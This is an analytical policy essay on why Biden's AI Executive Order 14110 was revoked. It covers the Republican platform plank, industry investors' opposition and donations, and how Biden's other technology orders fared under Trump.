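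In the platform, Republicans called the order "dangerous" and promised to repeal it, saying that it "hinders AI Innovation" and forces "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. In its place, they offered AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Censorship had been the only reason Trump gave in Iowa, but Republicans did not list it as a reason in the platform and alluded to it only by mentioning free speech. The plank appears in the chapter on the economy, under the heading "Champion Innovation", near promises about cryptocurrency.

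It is not publicly known who drafted the plank. Russell Vought, who had run the White House budget office in Trump's first term, was the platform committee's policy director, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New GOP platform reflects Trump’s dramatic reshaping of the party*. He may have overseen the wording, but that does not show that he wrote the sentence about AI. The RNC did not explain the plank to Defense One, and the Trump campaign did not answer questions from several news organizations.

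The technology industry may have influenced the plank. Fortune reported that the investor Ben Horowitz said he and his business partner, Marc Andreessen, had discussed the proposals with Trump at a dinner, though this does not establish that they suggested the plank. Trump's allies were also drafting an AI order, which would have begun an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations". The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024) revealed the draft two days after delegates adopted the platform. By then, people around Trump had a fuller case against Biden's policy than the one he had made in Iowa.

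### "Hinders AI Innovation"

Trade associations had been saying since the order came out that it would hinder innovation. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, told TIME that the order would create "new, complex burdens on small businesses and innovators". The reporting rule exempted small companies, so his criticism made more sense as a complaint about guidelines and regulations that agencies might write later.

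By July 2024 the order had placed very little burden on companies. A few large developers had answered one survey. Divyansh Kaushik of the consulting firm American Policy Ventures told Defense One that the order was largely about "information gathering". An unnamed source at a technology trade association said that, apart from the reporting rule, the effect of repeal would "likely be inconsequential" because many of the deadlines had already passed. If the order had been holding back innovation, someone at a technology trade association should have expected its repeal to matter more.

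One consequence of the order did bind organizations outside the technology industry. Defense One credited the order with contributing to a final regulation that applied nondiscrimination rules to AI in health programs, and revoking the order would not remove that regulation.

A narrower order would have faced this charge too. Technology companies most disliked the reporting rule, which an order on safety and security alone would have kept. Even without that rule, people who feared future regulation could have read any official AI safety guidelines as a sign that it was coming.

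### "Radical Leftwing ideas"

Republicans did not name the provisions they had in mind, but the order contained several that fit the phrase. Biden asked in section 7 for action against discrimination by algorithms in criminal justice, housing and public benefits. In the principles in section 2, he supported collective bargaining as a way for workers to benefit from AI. Under section 10, agencies had to check their own AI systems for bias. Biden also promised to recruit AI specialists "including from underserved communities", which The Post Millennial quoted in its report on Trump's pledge.

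The equity and civil rights provisions are the most likely target. Trump returned to the subject in January 2025, calling for AI free from "engineered social agendas". *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025) connected his language with Elon Musk's warnings about "woke AI", meaning AI that reflects liberal biases. It also noted that his new order repeated the platform's phrase "human flourishing". This repetition suggests that the platform's objections carried over into policy.

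This is the best evidence that the order's breadth mattered. An order limited to dangerous capabilities would have contained few of these provisions, and opponents would have found it harder to call left-wing. Polling also supports this. In an Ipsos survey from the autumn of 2023, reported by Defense One, more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans supported many of the order's initiatives, such as standards and tests to make AI safe. Only 39% of Republicans supported making it easier for highly skilled immigrants to come to the United States, and Republican support was also lower for the measures on AI in criminal justice and health care. Respondents judged separate proposals, not the whole order, but the results suggest that Biden attached policies unpopular with Republicans to popular ones.

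The Biden administration had publicized the order's breadth. Two days after the signing, Vice President Kamala Harris took the order to a summit in London on catastrophic risks from AI and argued for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk". She gave the example of a pensioner who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked whether that was not "existential for him". The order's defenders used similar arguments when the platform came out. David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law warned that without the order, agencies would not know whether their systems were "making decisions based on race or sex". These concerns are serious, and a president who wanted to address them needed some policy for doing so, but including them in the order made it easy for a Republican to see it as a civil rights policy that also covered AI safety.

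Removing section 7 would not have removed every reference to discrimination from the order. The safety tests depended on the order's definition of red-teaming, which included looking for "harmful or discriminatory outputs". A critic determined to find politics in the safety provisions could have cited that phrase. Ami Fields-Meyer, who worked on the order in the White House, feared that Republicans already regarded its national security safeguards as "radical liberal ideas".

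Biden could have used the language of Trump's own AI orders to ask agencies to test their systems for unfair treatment, without including a section on equity. In 2019 Trump had told agencies to "protect civil liberties, privacy and American values" when they used AI, and at the end of his first term he signed an order promoting "trustworthy" AI in government. Using this language would have lost Biden some support on the left, and it is hard to know how many Republicans it would have reassured.

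On 18 December 2024, the House Judiciary Committee's Republicans combined the complaints about bias and censorship in a staff report, *Censorship's Next Frontier*. They accused the Biden administration of trying to control AI to suppress free speech. The report came out six weeks after Trump won the election and more than a year after his pledge, so it cannot explain the pledge or the platform. But it shows that the reason Trump gave in Cedar Rapids had become an official position of House Republicans by the time he took office.

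Objections to "woke AI" also continued after Trump revoked Biden's order. Fortune (2025) described Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 as a mixture of the technology industry's wish list and attacks on "woke AI". Those attacks had to be about something other than the order, mainly the chatbots that private companies build. The order was a convenient target for such objections in 2024, but it did not cause them.

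### The sequence of events

The reasons people gave for opposing the order changed between its signing and its revocation.

| Date | Event | Main complaint about the order |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs the order | |
| 3 November 2023 | Gary Schmitt of the American Enterprise Institute publishes an article on the DPA | Misuse of the DPA |
| 2 December 2023 | Trump promises to cancel the order | Censorship |
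| December 2023 | Cathy McMorris Rodgers, Mike Rounds and other Republicans in Congress object | Use of the DPA; fear of licensing |
| December 2023 | Horowitz says that his firm will oppose candidates hostile to technology | Regulation of "math, FLOPs and R&D" |
| 26 January 2024 | The Commerce Department sends companies its first mandatory survey | |
| February 2024 | Attorneys general of 20 states write to the commerce secretary | No legal basis |
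| 21 March 2024 | A House subcommittee holds a hearing on "White House overreach" | Use of the DPA; excessive regulation |
| 8 July 2024 | An RNC committee approves the platform | Innovation; "Radical Leftwing ideas" |
| 15 July 2024 | Convention delegates adopt the platform | The same |
| July 2024 | Musk, Andreessen and Horowitz endorse Trump | Onerous regulation, according to Andreessen |
| September 2024 | The Commerce Department proposes quarterly reports | |
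| 5 November 2024 | Trump wins the election | |
| 18 December 2024 | House Judiciary Republicans publish their staff report | Censorship |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the order | None specific to AI |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14179 | Barriers to innovation; "ideological bias" |

These dates rule out several explanations of the pledge. The investors' endorsements, the attorneys general's letter and the House hearing all came too late to prompt it. Trump also made the pledge before the Commerce Department sent any company a mandatory survey, so he cannot have been reacting to the rule's practical effects. Most of the organized campaign against the use of the DPA came after the pledge.

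Schmitt, NetChoice and others had criticized the order by the time of the rally, so their objections could have influenced Trump's promise. The Washington Examiner's report *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI* mentioned that some people were calling the order an overreach, and Trump could have heard this from an adviser. But if these criticisms had persuaded him, it is odd that he did not use them, since a complaint about the order's use of an emergency law would have suited a speech that portrayed Biden as a tyrant.

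That week's politics also make it less likely that Trump was doing the critics a favor. A political group from the same Koch network as Americans for Prosperity Foundation, one of those critics, had just endorsed Nikki Haley, a rival for the nomination. However, a former Iowa director of Americans for Prosperity endorsed Trump at the rally.

The campaign against the order may still have mattered, even though it came after Trump's pledge. Thirteen months passed between the pledge and the revocation, and politicians forget many promises sooner than that. Trump did not seem very attached to this one. In his 92-minute convention speech he mentioned AI once, to say how much electricity it would need. The platform's charge that the order hindered innovation came from the order's critics, not from his remarks in Iowa, and their work may have kept him from dropping the promise. However, Trump revoked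 dozens of Biden's orders on his first day back in office, and most of them had never faced a campaign.

### Backlash or ordinary opposition

In the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, the institute's Adam Thierer, who had testified against the order in March, called the plank an "unsurprising backlash" to Biden's "overzealous move" to act alone on AI policy. He argued that Biden should have worked with Congress and had provoked Republicans by issuing a "massive" executive order instead.

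This argument has some merit. Trump's campaign managers boasted that the platform was "concise and digestible", yet it included a promise to cancel one executive order about a technology that few voters considered a priority. A party acting out of habit might have promised only to undo Biden's policies in general. The phrase "Radical Leftwing ideas" also corresponds to real provisions in the order, which supports Thierer's complaint about the order's size.

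But neither Trump nor the platform gave Thierer's main reason, that Biden had bypassed Congress. Neither asked Congress to pass an AI law instead, and Trump replaced the order with another executive order. Thierer was describing what he and other free-market critics disliked about the order, and he seems to have assumed the party shared their reasons.

Ordinary partisan opposition explains Trump's pledge better than it explains the Republican platform. Trump attacked the order in a list of complaints about Biden. He cited an admission that Mayorkas does not appear to have made, and he used terms that conservatives had applied to Mayorkas's department before the order existed. By July 2024, however, the party had a specific case against the order, based partly on its breadth. Republicans probably would not have accused a narrower order of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas," but Trump would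 probably still have promised to cancel it.

Thierer also told Defense One that the order "quickly politicized this issue and derailed the bipartisan momentum for legislative action". Congress did fail to pass a broad AI law, but it had not been close to passing one in October 2023 either. The parties also continued to cooperate in the House, where Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up a bipartisan task force on AI in February 2024, after the order and Trump's pledge. They received its recommendations on 17 December 2024, according to the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024). The Judiciary Committee's Republicans published their report on censorship the next day.

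## The technology investors who backed Trump

On 14 December 2023, twelve days after Trump promised to cancel Executive Order 14110, Ben Horowitz announced that his firm would start giving money to political candidates. Horowitz and Marc Andreessen run Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invested early in Facebook, Slack and Lyft. Both had long been Democrats, but they endorsed Trump in July 2024 and helped pay for his campaign. They also criticized the order repeatedly, so they are the people in the technology industry it is most likely to have pushed toward the Republicans, if it pushed anyone.

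### From manifesto to endorsement

Andreessen was attacking AI regulation months before Biden signed the order. In June 2023 he published a 7,000-word manifesto against "doomers" (Gordon, 2023, *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*). A month later he compared the campaign for AI rules to Prohibition, when Baptists who sincerely hated alcohol gave cover to bootleggers who profited from the ban. He argued that people with honest fears about AI were giving cover to companies that wanted rules written in their favor (Fortune, 2023).

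The order turned this argument into a campaign. The Press Herald reported that Andreessen Horowitz sent Biden a letter of concern signed by the heads of Shopify, the coding company Replit and the French AI company Mistral. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said that most AI engineers had been watching the debate from afar, and that the order showed them regulation could come sooner than expected. Casado had a reason to exaggerate because he was trying to rally those engineers, but his remark is some of the most direct evidence that the order alarmed people who had stayed out of politics.

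In the December announcement, *Politics and the Future*, Horowitz (2023) promised to support candidates who favored technology and oppose those who wanted to "choke off" its development. He wanted AI to obey the law "without regulating math, FLOPs, methods of R&D, and other misguided ideas". Biden's order had set its compute threshold in FLOPs (floating-point operations), so Horowitz almost certainly had the order in mind, although he did not name it. He also asked for clearer rules on cryptocurrency and looser ones on biological research.

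Seven weeks later, the two partners judged the order quite differently. On 30 January 2024, Andreessen told the economist Tyler Cowen that it was "quite benign in terms of its just flat-out directives" and that the best thing about it was that it "didn't overtly attempt to kill AI" (Conversations with Tyler, *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism*, 2024). At about the same time, Horowitz was in Washington to meet lawmakers and White House officials, and called parts of the order "stunningly obviously regulatory capture" (Axios, 2024). He also blamed himself and other investors for not joining the conversation earlier.

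By July, Andreessen sounded much more alarmed. The two men published a manifesto on 5 July and endorsed Trump in a podcast on 16 July. Biden had not changed the order in the meantime, so something else must explain most of the change in Andreessen's tone.

### Startups against incumbents

In their manifesto, *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) argued that successful companies try to "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by lobbying for rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. Economists call this regulatory capture. A rule can keep newcomers out even if nobody intends it to, because a lawyer or a safety test costs a startup as much as it costs Google, which has far more revenue to cover the expense.

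The fear had some basis in what large companies were asking for. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had called for a licensing system, and Microsoft's Brad Smith had supported one in testimony to Congress. Requiring a license to train or release models could well have kept small companies out.

But Biden did not create a license. The compute threshold for reporting covered at most 15 companies, all of them rich, which is the opposite of what the investors described. A startup would have had to report only once it could pay for one of the largest training runs in the world. In section 5, Biden also told agencies to promote competition in AI, stop dominant firms from disadvantaging rivals, and help small businesses.

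The threshold might eventually have caught smaller companies. Computing power gets cheaper, so a number of operations that only the largest companies can afford today may fit a startup's budget some years later. Biden let the department update the threshold, which could have solved this problem or made it worse. Horowitz objected on different grounds, that the threshold would be too difficult to enforce, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it would crush startups.

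The investors were also worried about open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. Many startups build products on them instead of paying OpenAI or Google. The order did not restrict open models and only directed a Commerce Department agency to study their risks and benefits. Two weeks after the endorsement, that agency recommended against restricting them for the time being. The reporting rule, which applied only to models above the threshold, did suit open models poorly, because it required developers to report how they protected their weights from theft, even if they planned to release them publicly.

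Andreessen's complaint to Cowen has the most support in the order's text. He said the order "green-lit essentially 15 different regulatory agencies" to bring AI under their control in undefined ways, and predicted a long period of confusion. Biden did give tasks to dozens of agencies and encouraged independent regulators to use their existing powers. A startup selling medical or lending software could reasonably wonder which of them would write rules for it, even if it was far below any compute threshold. Andreessen was objecting to the order's breadth, and limiting it to the largest models would have addressed most of his objection.

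Hetzner's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* quotes Andreessen warning in July that officials would "enshrine basically an OPEC of AI", a cartel of a few approved companies. Nothing in the order would have created one. The article also wrongly says that the order regulated who could operate supercomputers.

The two investors were also imperfect spokesmen for small companies. Axios' *Tech's billionaires warm to Trump* noted that Andreessen sat on Meta's board and that their firm owned a stake in OpenAI. The firm also issued a joint statement on AI policy with Microsoft, according to Neowin's *Microsoft and A16z offer policy ideas for AI startups*. These ties make it harder to treat the dispute as one between small and large companies, though they do not make the investors' argument wrong, and Meta's interest in open models partly matched that of startups.

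### The tax proposal and cryptocurrency

AI was one of three main reasons the investors gave for supporting Trump. The other two, a tax proposal and the government's treatment of cryptocurrency, were unrelated to the order.

Biden's Treasury Department had proposed that people worth more than $100 million pay a 25% annual tax on unrealized capital gains, which are increases in the value of assets they have not sold. As Andreessen read the proposal, a founder whose shares rose by $200 million when investors raised their valuation of the startup would owe $50 million in cash, and could raise it only by selling part of the company. He predicted that few people would found startups under such a tax and that venture capital would end. He called the proposal "the final straw" and "the thing that tipped me hard on top of everything else". The tax needed the approval of Congress, so he was reacting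 to a danger that was not imminent, as he was with AI.

The government had already acted on cryptocurrency. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investments, was bringing cases against companies one at a time, and Biden had vetoed a measure that would have made it easier for banks to hold customers' cryptocurrency. Andreessen, whose firm was one of the industry's largest investors, called the government's approach "a brutal assault on a nascent industry". Axios' *Crypto VCs split on the election* judged this the grievance the two men took most personally, and Horowitz called it "probably the most emotional topic" before moving on to AI.

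They also resented their lack of access. They had met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, but not Biden himself, and the chair of the SEC had turned down at least half a dozen requests. Trump hosted them for a three-hour dinner at his golf club. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, a hostile opinion piece, concludes that access was the real motive. It quotes the investor Jason Calacanis, who said Silicon Valley was angry because "Biden didn't return their calls". Calacanis was speaking about the industry, not these two men specifically, and people can want both attention and better policy. Still, the two men spent enough of the podcast on unanswered requests to suggest that a meeting with Biden might have softened their opposition.

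### What they gave

Federal filings show how the two men divided their political money.

| Reported | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC | $44 million from the firm |
| October 2024 | Trump's campaign and the Republican Party | $844,600 from Andreessen |
| October to December 2024 | Super PACs supporting Trump | At least $4.5 million from Andreessen, $2.5 million from Horowitz |
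| January 2026 | Leading the Future, an AI super PAC | $12.5 million from each |
| April 2026 | Leading the Future | $25 million from the two together |

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise unlimited sums but may not give them to a candidate. *Andreessen Horowitz founders the latest to stake Trump* (Chapman and Allison, 2024) reported the gifts to Fairshake. *Silicon Valley’s Andreessen, Horowitz Give Millions to Trump* (Bloomberg, 2024) reported that Andreessen and Horowitz each made a first donation of $2.5 million to a pro-Trump super PAC within days of Kamala Harris replacing Biden as the Democratic candidate in late July. *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* (The Free Press, December 2024) gives the larger figure for Andreessen.

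Their firm had therefore given Fairshake more than five times what the two men are known to have spent on electing Trump. This fits the view that cryptocurrency mattered most to them, though the comparison may slightly understate how much AI mattered, because no large super PAC for the AI industry existed yet. They gave heavily to one after Trump had revoked the order, as Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) and *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) show. By then they were fighting state laws, so they evidently did not need Biden's order as a reason to spend against AI regulation.

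Horowitz's loyalty to Trump was also limited. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that in October 2024 he emailed his staff that he would make a "significant" donation to support Harris. In the same email he called the Biden administration "exceptionally destructive on tech policy", according to Fox Business' *Tech venture capitalist to donate to Harris after supporting Trump*. The donation had not appeared in federal filings by mid-October. If the order had been decisive for him, he would have had little reason to help the vice president who had promoted it abroad.

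### The meetings in May 2024

After the election, Andreessen gave another explanation for his endorsement. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reported that he told the journalist Bari Weiss in December 2024 that meetings with Biden officials that May had been "absolutely horrifying" and had played a key role in his decision. He said the officials had advised him not to fund AI startups, and he came away believing that they wanted the government to control AI through a few large companies.

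Andreessen was telling the story before Trump won. In the July podcast, he described an official who said that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. The timing of the May meetings also fits his account, since they fell between his mild verdict in January and his alarm in July.

Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, disputed this picture of the policy in general terms. When the journalist Ezra Klein raised Andreessen's criticism with him after Biden left office, Buchanan answered that a government needs to understand what it is doing before it acts. He said the administration had tried to build institutions, such as the AI Safety Institute, that would prepare its successors to manage the technology. The policy he described was very different from a plan for a cartel, but his account does not establish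 what anyone said in May 2024.

Altman, whose company would have gained from such a plan, rejected Andreessen's account more directly. "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing," he told Weiss, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He said that OpenAI and other companies had met the administration but that nobody had proposed limiting AI to a few firms. Altman had an interest in denying the account, but he was no longer trying to please Biden's officials, since in the same interview he doubted that they were competent enough to carry out a conspiracy.

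David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's AI adviser, called Andreessen's account "True" in March 2026, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group. Sacks had not been a Biden official, so his agreement adds little evidence.

Andreessen may have mistaken an official's speculation about extreme measures for policy. Even if he reported the remarks accurately, they were not in the order, and officials with those views could have made them under a narrower order or none at all. But the remarks would have given him a sensible reason to see a mild reporting rule as the first step toward something worse.

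### A divided industry

The largest AI companies did not join the attack. In the week after the signing, Google and Anthropic declined to comment to the Press Herald. Microsoft pointed to Smith's testimony in favor of licensing, and OpenAI pointed to a post in which Altman supported rules for established companies building powerful models but warned against harming competition. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic backed a statement from that week's AI Safety Summit in Britain that governments should have a role in testing models. Although none of the companies praised the order in these responses, several had asked for more regulation than Biden imposed.

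Trade associations were more hostile to the order than some of their members. NetChoice attacked it, although its members Google, Meta and Amazon had publicly welcomed outside oversight of their models a few months earlier. A trade association can oppose a rule on its members' behalf while they stay on good terms with the White House, so the big companies may have been less content than their silence suggested.

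Two days after Horowitz's announcement, Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (2023) described a deepening split among venture capitalists. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and the investor Mark Cuban both had money in cryptocurrency and faced the same AI policy, yet stayed with the Democrats. Elon Musk said he would give Trump's effort far more than Andreessen or Horowitz did, but he had called for a pause in advanced AI development in 2023, so his support for Trump is very unlikely to have been a protest against too much caution about AI.

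By the time Trump revoked the order, even its critics in the industry had trouble explaining what was wrong with it. Alexandr Wang, the head of the AI company Scale, came to Washington for the inauguration, and his only clear criticism was of the order's length. He complained that it "had a lot in it" but would not name a harmful provision, and he said his company strongly agreed with some parts, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety*. Wang had worked with Biden's administration and wanted to work with Trump's, so he had reasons to be vague.

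### Whether the money mattered

The order probably accounts for a small part of the industry's move toward Trump. Andreessen and Horowitz could cite it, and it helped them recruit engineers and founders. But they already opposed AI regulation, and the tax proposal and cryptocurrency cases alone would probably have turned them against Biden. A narrower order would have resolved Andreessen's complaint about 15 agencies but not Horowitz's complaint about FLOPs.

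Their money came too late to produce Trump's promise, which he made before Horowitz announced that the firm would fund candidates. The Republican platform repeated the promise before either man is known to have given to a pro-Trump super PAC. The dinner with Trump could more plausibly have influenced the platform. Andreessen said on the podcast that the dinner was ten days earlier. Horowitz and Andreessen's *Trump Vs. Biden* (2024), the firm's page for the episode, says that it discusses the 13 July attempt on Trump's life. The dinner therefore took place between about 3 and 6 July, just before a party committee approved the platform on 8 July.

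Techdirt says that Trump rewrote part of his platform after the dinner, but the passages it quotes show only that Andreessen read the plank aloud and said he and Horowitz had "confirmed all this" with Trump. Horowitz recalled Trump telling them that AI was "very scary" but that America had to beat China. The two investors may have encouraged Trump to stress innovation over censorship.

Donations can also keep a politician from dropping a promise. Leaving the order in place might have annoyed two rich supporters, but there is no sign that Trump considered doing so, and their gifts were small compared with the $285 million his campaign operation held at the start of July 2024.

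The firm had more influence over what came after the order. By February 2026, senior White House officials were regularly calling its chief lobbyist about AI policy before any other outsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026). But the firm's influence had limits, and in June 2026 Trump's administration restricted access to the most advanced models. Sacks objected publicly, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), but Techdirt found no public protest from Andreessen or Horowitz.

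## Which of Biden's other orders survived

Executive Order 14110 was the only order mainly about digital technology that Trump revoked on his first day. He left in place Biden's orders on cybersecurity, investment in Chinese technology, foreign access to personal data and AI data centers, although he later rewrote one and replaced another. These orders are the closest available evidence on whether a narrower AI order would have lasted.

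### Seven comparable policies

At least seven of Biden's other policies affected AI companies or the wider technology industry. Five were executive orders, one was a national security memorandum (a presidential instruction to defense and intelligence agencies), and one was a Commerce Department regulation on exporting AI chips.

| Policy | Subject and breadth | Burden on companies | Framing | What Trump did |
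|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | AI in eight policy areas | Reports from at most 15 companies | Safety, rights and innovation | Revoked it on his first day |
| Executive Order 14028, May 2021 | Cybersecurity of agencies and their suppliers | Security requirements for firms that sell software to agencies | Hacking | Left it in place |
| Executive Order 14105, August 2023 | Investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI | Bans on some investments, notices for others | Threat from China | Left it in place |
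| Executive Order 14117, February 2024 | Foreign access to Americans' bulk personal data | Bans and security rules for firms in many industries | Threat from China, Russia and four other countries | Left it in place and enforced it |
| National security memorandum on AI, October 2024 | Military and intelligence uses of AI | Voluntary testing of models | Competition with rivals, with limits on government use | Reviewed it, then issued his own |
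| Executive Order 14141, 14 January 2025 | AI data centers on federal land | Clean power and labor conditions for firms that lease sites | National security and clean energy | Revoked and replaced it in July 2025 |
| AI chip export rule, January 2025 | Exports of AI chips and model weights to most of the world | Licenses and limits on sales | Keeping advanced AI from rivals | Dropped it in May 2025 |
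| Executive Order 14144, 16 January 2025 | Cybersecurity, with one section on AI | Proof of secure practices from software suppliers | Hacking by China and others | Cut and amended it in June 2025 |

Executive Orders 14105 and 14117 are the most informative because they share features that critics disliked in the AI order. Biden based both on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and both impose duties on private companies, with penalties for violations. Under Executive Order 14105, the Treasury Department uses training computation to determine which investments in Chinese AI Americans must report and which they may not make. The lowest of its thresholds is 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the figure in the AI order's reporting rule for most models. Trump kept both orders, and in December 2025 Congress wrote controls on investment in Chinese technology into law.

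An order could therefore rely on an emergency law, impose a legal duty on companies and set a compute threshold without Trump revoking it. Congress wrote the emergency powers act for foreign threats, so Biden's use of it was easier to defend than his use of the Defense Production Act. The comparison still weakens the claim that his reliance on an emergency law led to the AI order's repeal.

These two orders most likely survived because they restrict dealings with China, which Trump also wanted to do. They also gave him powers, and a new president is more likely to keep an order that strengthens his influence, according to *Why Revoking Trump's Executive Orders Isn't Enough To Undo Their Effects*. Influence can't be the whole explanation, since the reporting rule would have given Trump information about the country's largest AI companies and he gave it up.

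The chip export rule did not survive, although it had a national security purpose. It would have required licenses for many sales of advanced chips, including to friendly countries, and Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, publicly attacked it. Two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it. Of all these policies, the chip rule is the clearest case of a costly policy that drew a rich opponent and was quickly reversed, whereas the AI order cost its rich opponents almost nothing.

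It is harder to tell whether the October 2024 memorandum survived. On his first day back in office, Trump called for a review of Biden's national security memoranda, and by June 2026 he had issued one of his own on AI, as DeCesare (2026) reported in *What Trump's Frontier Models EO & AI National Security Memo Mean for GovCons*. A new memorandum does not necessarily cancel an older one, so this case is little evidence either way.

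On his first day in office, Trump revoked an order on jobs for AmeriCorps alumni that Biden had signed on 16 January 2025, the same day as Executive Order 14144. His staff had evidently gone through Biden's last week of orders and chosen among them, so haste does not explain why he left the other technology orders in place that day.

### The orders Trump rewrote

Trump amended Biden's Executive Order 14144 in June 2025 with Executive Order 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). He removed the section on fraud and digital identity and the requirement that software suppliers prove their security practices. He cut the section on AI down to opening data sets on cyber defense to academic researchers and tracking security flaws in AI software. But he kept a plan to require connected consumer devices sold to agencies to carry a government security label.

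Trump also edited an older order on sanctions against hackers, changing "any person" to "any foreign person" in two places. This addressed a worry about how the government might treat Americans without repealing the order. He could have edited the AI order too, deleting the reporting rule and section 7, on civil rights, and keeping the rest.

Executive Order 14144 survived, but with much less in it. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) describes Executive Order 14306 as a shift from concentrating responsibility for cybersecurity in the federal government to passing it to industry or dropping it. A narrower AI order might have survived the same way, losing the provisions its supporters cared about most. One of the two Trump orders covered in Kelley's *Trump signs 2 orders to prepare the US for a quantum future* (2026) returned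 to a subject of Executive Order 14144, protection against quantum computers that could break today's encryption.

The data center order fared worse, although Trump shared its main aim of having companies build AI data centers on federal land. *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), Trump's Executive Order 14318, revokes Biden's order in one sentence and then offers companies federal land, loans and faster environmental reviews. Trump dropped Biden's conditions on clean power and labor, and his list of eligible power equipment includes gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal.

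Biden had signed the data center order only six days before Trump took office, so opponents had no time to build a campaign against it. Trump still replaced it, which is good evidence that he would replace a Biden order on AI without a backlash against it. But he waited six months and kept the basic idea, which suggests that he objected to particular conditions in the order.

Two of Biden's other technology orders make the pattern of survival look weaker. Trump revoked Biden's 2022 order on digital assets three days after taking office, although it mostly asked agencies for studies. In March 2025 he revoked an order promoting biotechnology, and the White House complained that Biden had used environmental policy as a cover for funding radical biotechnology projects. Neither order imposed much on companies. But neither of Trump's mass revocations included Biden's orders on a quantum advisory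 committee and on the government's use of commercial spyware. Counting these four orders and the five executive orders in the table, Trump revoked three of nine.

### Trump's AI orders under Biden

When Biden took office in 2021, he inherited two AI orders from Trump and revoked neither. Executive Order 13859, from February 2019, directed agencies to promote AI research, share data and train workers. Executive Order 13960, from December 2020, set principles for agencies' own use of AI and directed them to publish lists of the systems they used.

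Biden also built on Trump's second AI order, Executive Order 13960. In section 10 of Executive Order 14110, he gave each agency's new chief AI officer responsibilities from Trump's order, along with some from his own equity order of February 2023. A president's AI policy could therefore survive a change of party, at least while few voters were paying attention to AI.

Trump's orders were easier to keep than Biden's. They instructed agencies and put no direct duty on AI developers. They also contained little that Democrats would dislike, and Biden had not campaigned against them. An order only on government use of AI, like Executive Order 13960, might have had a fair chance of surviving in 2025, but it would have done nothing about the most dangerous models.

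### How often presidents revoke orders

Most executive orders are never revoked. Political scientists James Pfiffner and Joshua Lee counted 4,244 orders by presidents from Truman to Obama, of which later presidents had reversed 508, or 12%. In Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* (2017), they reported that no new president had reversed more than eight in his first 30 days. George W. Bush reversed the most over a whole presidency, 64.

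Trump revoked 67 of Biden's 162 orders, or 41%, in one day. The share is roughly half if orders on sanctions, pay scales, lines of succession and similar routine matters are excluded. He did nothing similar in his first term. *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on how presidents alter earlier orders, reports that he revoked eleven of Obama's orders after taking office in 2017, and that Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009. Revocation rates from earlier decades are therefore a poor guide to January 2025.

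Estimates of the long-run revocation rate also depend on how revocations are counted. *Between Two Fires* reports that 31% of orders from 1949 to 2013 were revoked and 21% were amended. Pfiffner and Lee's much lower figure probably leaves out Reagan's mass revocation in 1986 of more than 360 orders that his White House called obsolete or inactive.

*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower 2017) is the best-known attempt to explain which executive orders last. Sharece Thrower, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, applied survival analysis to orders from 1937 to 2013. Medical researchers use this method to study how long patients live. Here it estimates how a trait changes an order's risk of being revoked at any given time, if the order has lasted until then.

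Anonymous study notes on the article, Knowt's *Thrower 2017 AJPS- To Revoke or Not Revoke*, report that the risk of revocation was 20% lower for orders signed under divided government, 30% lower for orders based on recent statutes and 24% lower for orders on foreign policy. The risk was higher when the sitting president and the president who signed the order belonged to different parties.

These results give mixed predictions for Biden's AI order. Republicans controlled the House when he signed it, which should have made it less likely to be revoked. Thrower attributes this effect to presidents writing more moderate orders when they face an opposing Congress, but critics would say Biden did not. The order was mostly domestic, its most disputed provision rested on a statute from 1950, and the next president came from the other party. Executive Orders 14105 and 14117, which had foreign targets,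 better fit Thrower's pattern for durable orders.

In *Executive Action that Lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky repeated Thrower's analysis and found that the data omitted 20 revocations and credited 65 others to the wrong president. Reagan's 1986 order accounted for about 23% of the revocations. After they corrected the errors, several of Thrower's effects changed size or direction depending on which other variables they included. Disagreement between the president who issued an order and the sitting president was the most reliable predictor of revocation.

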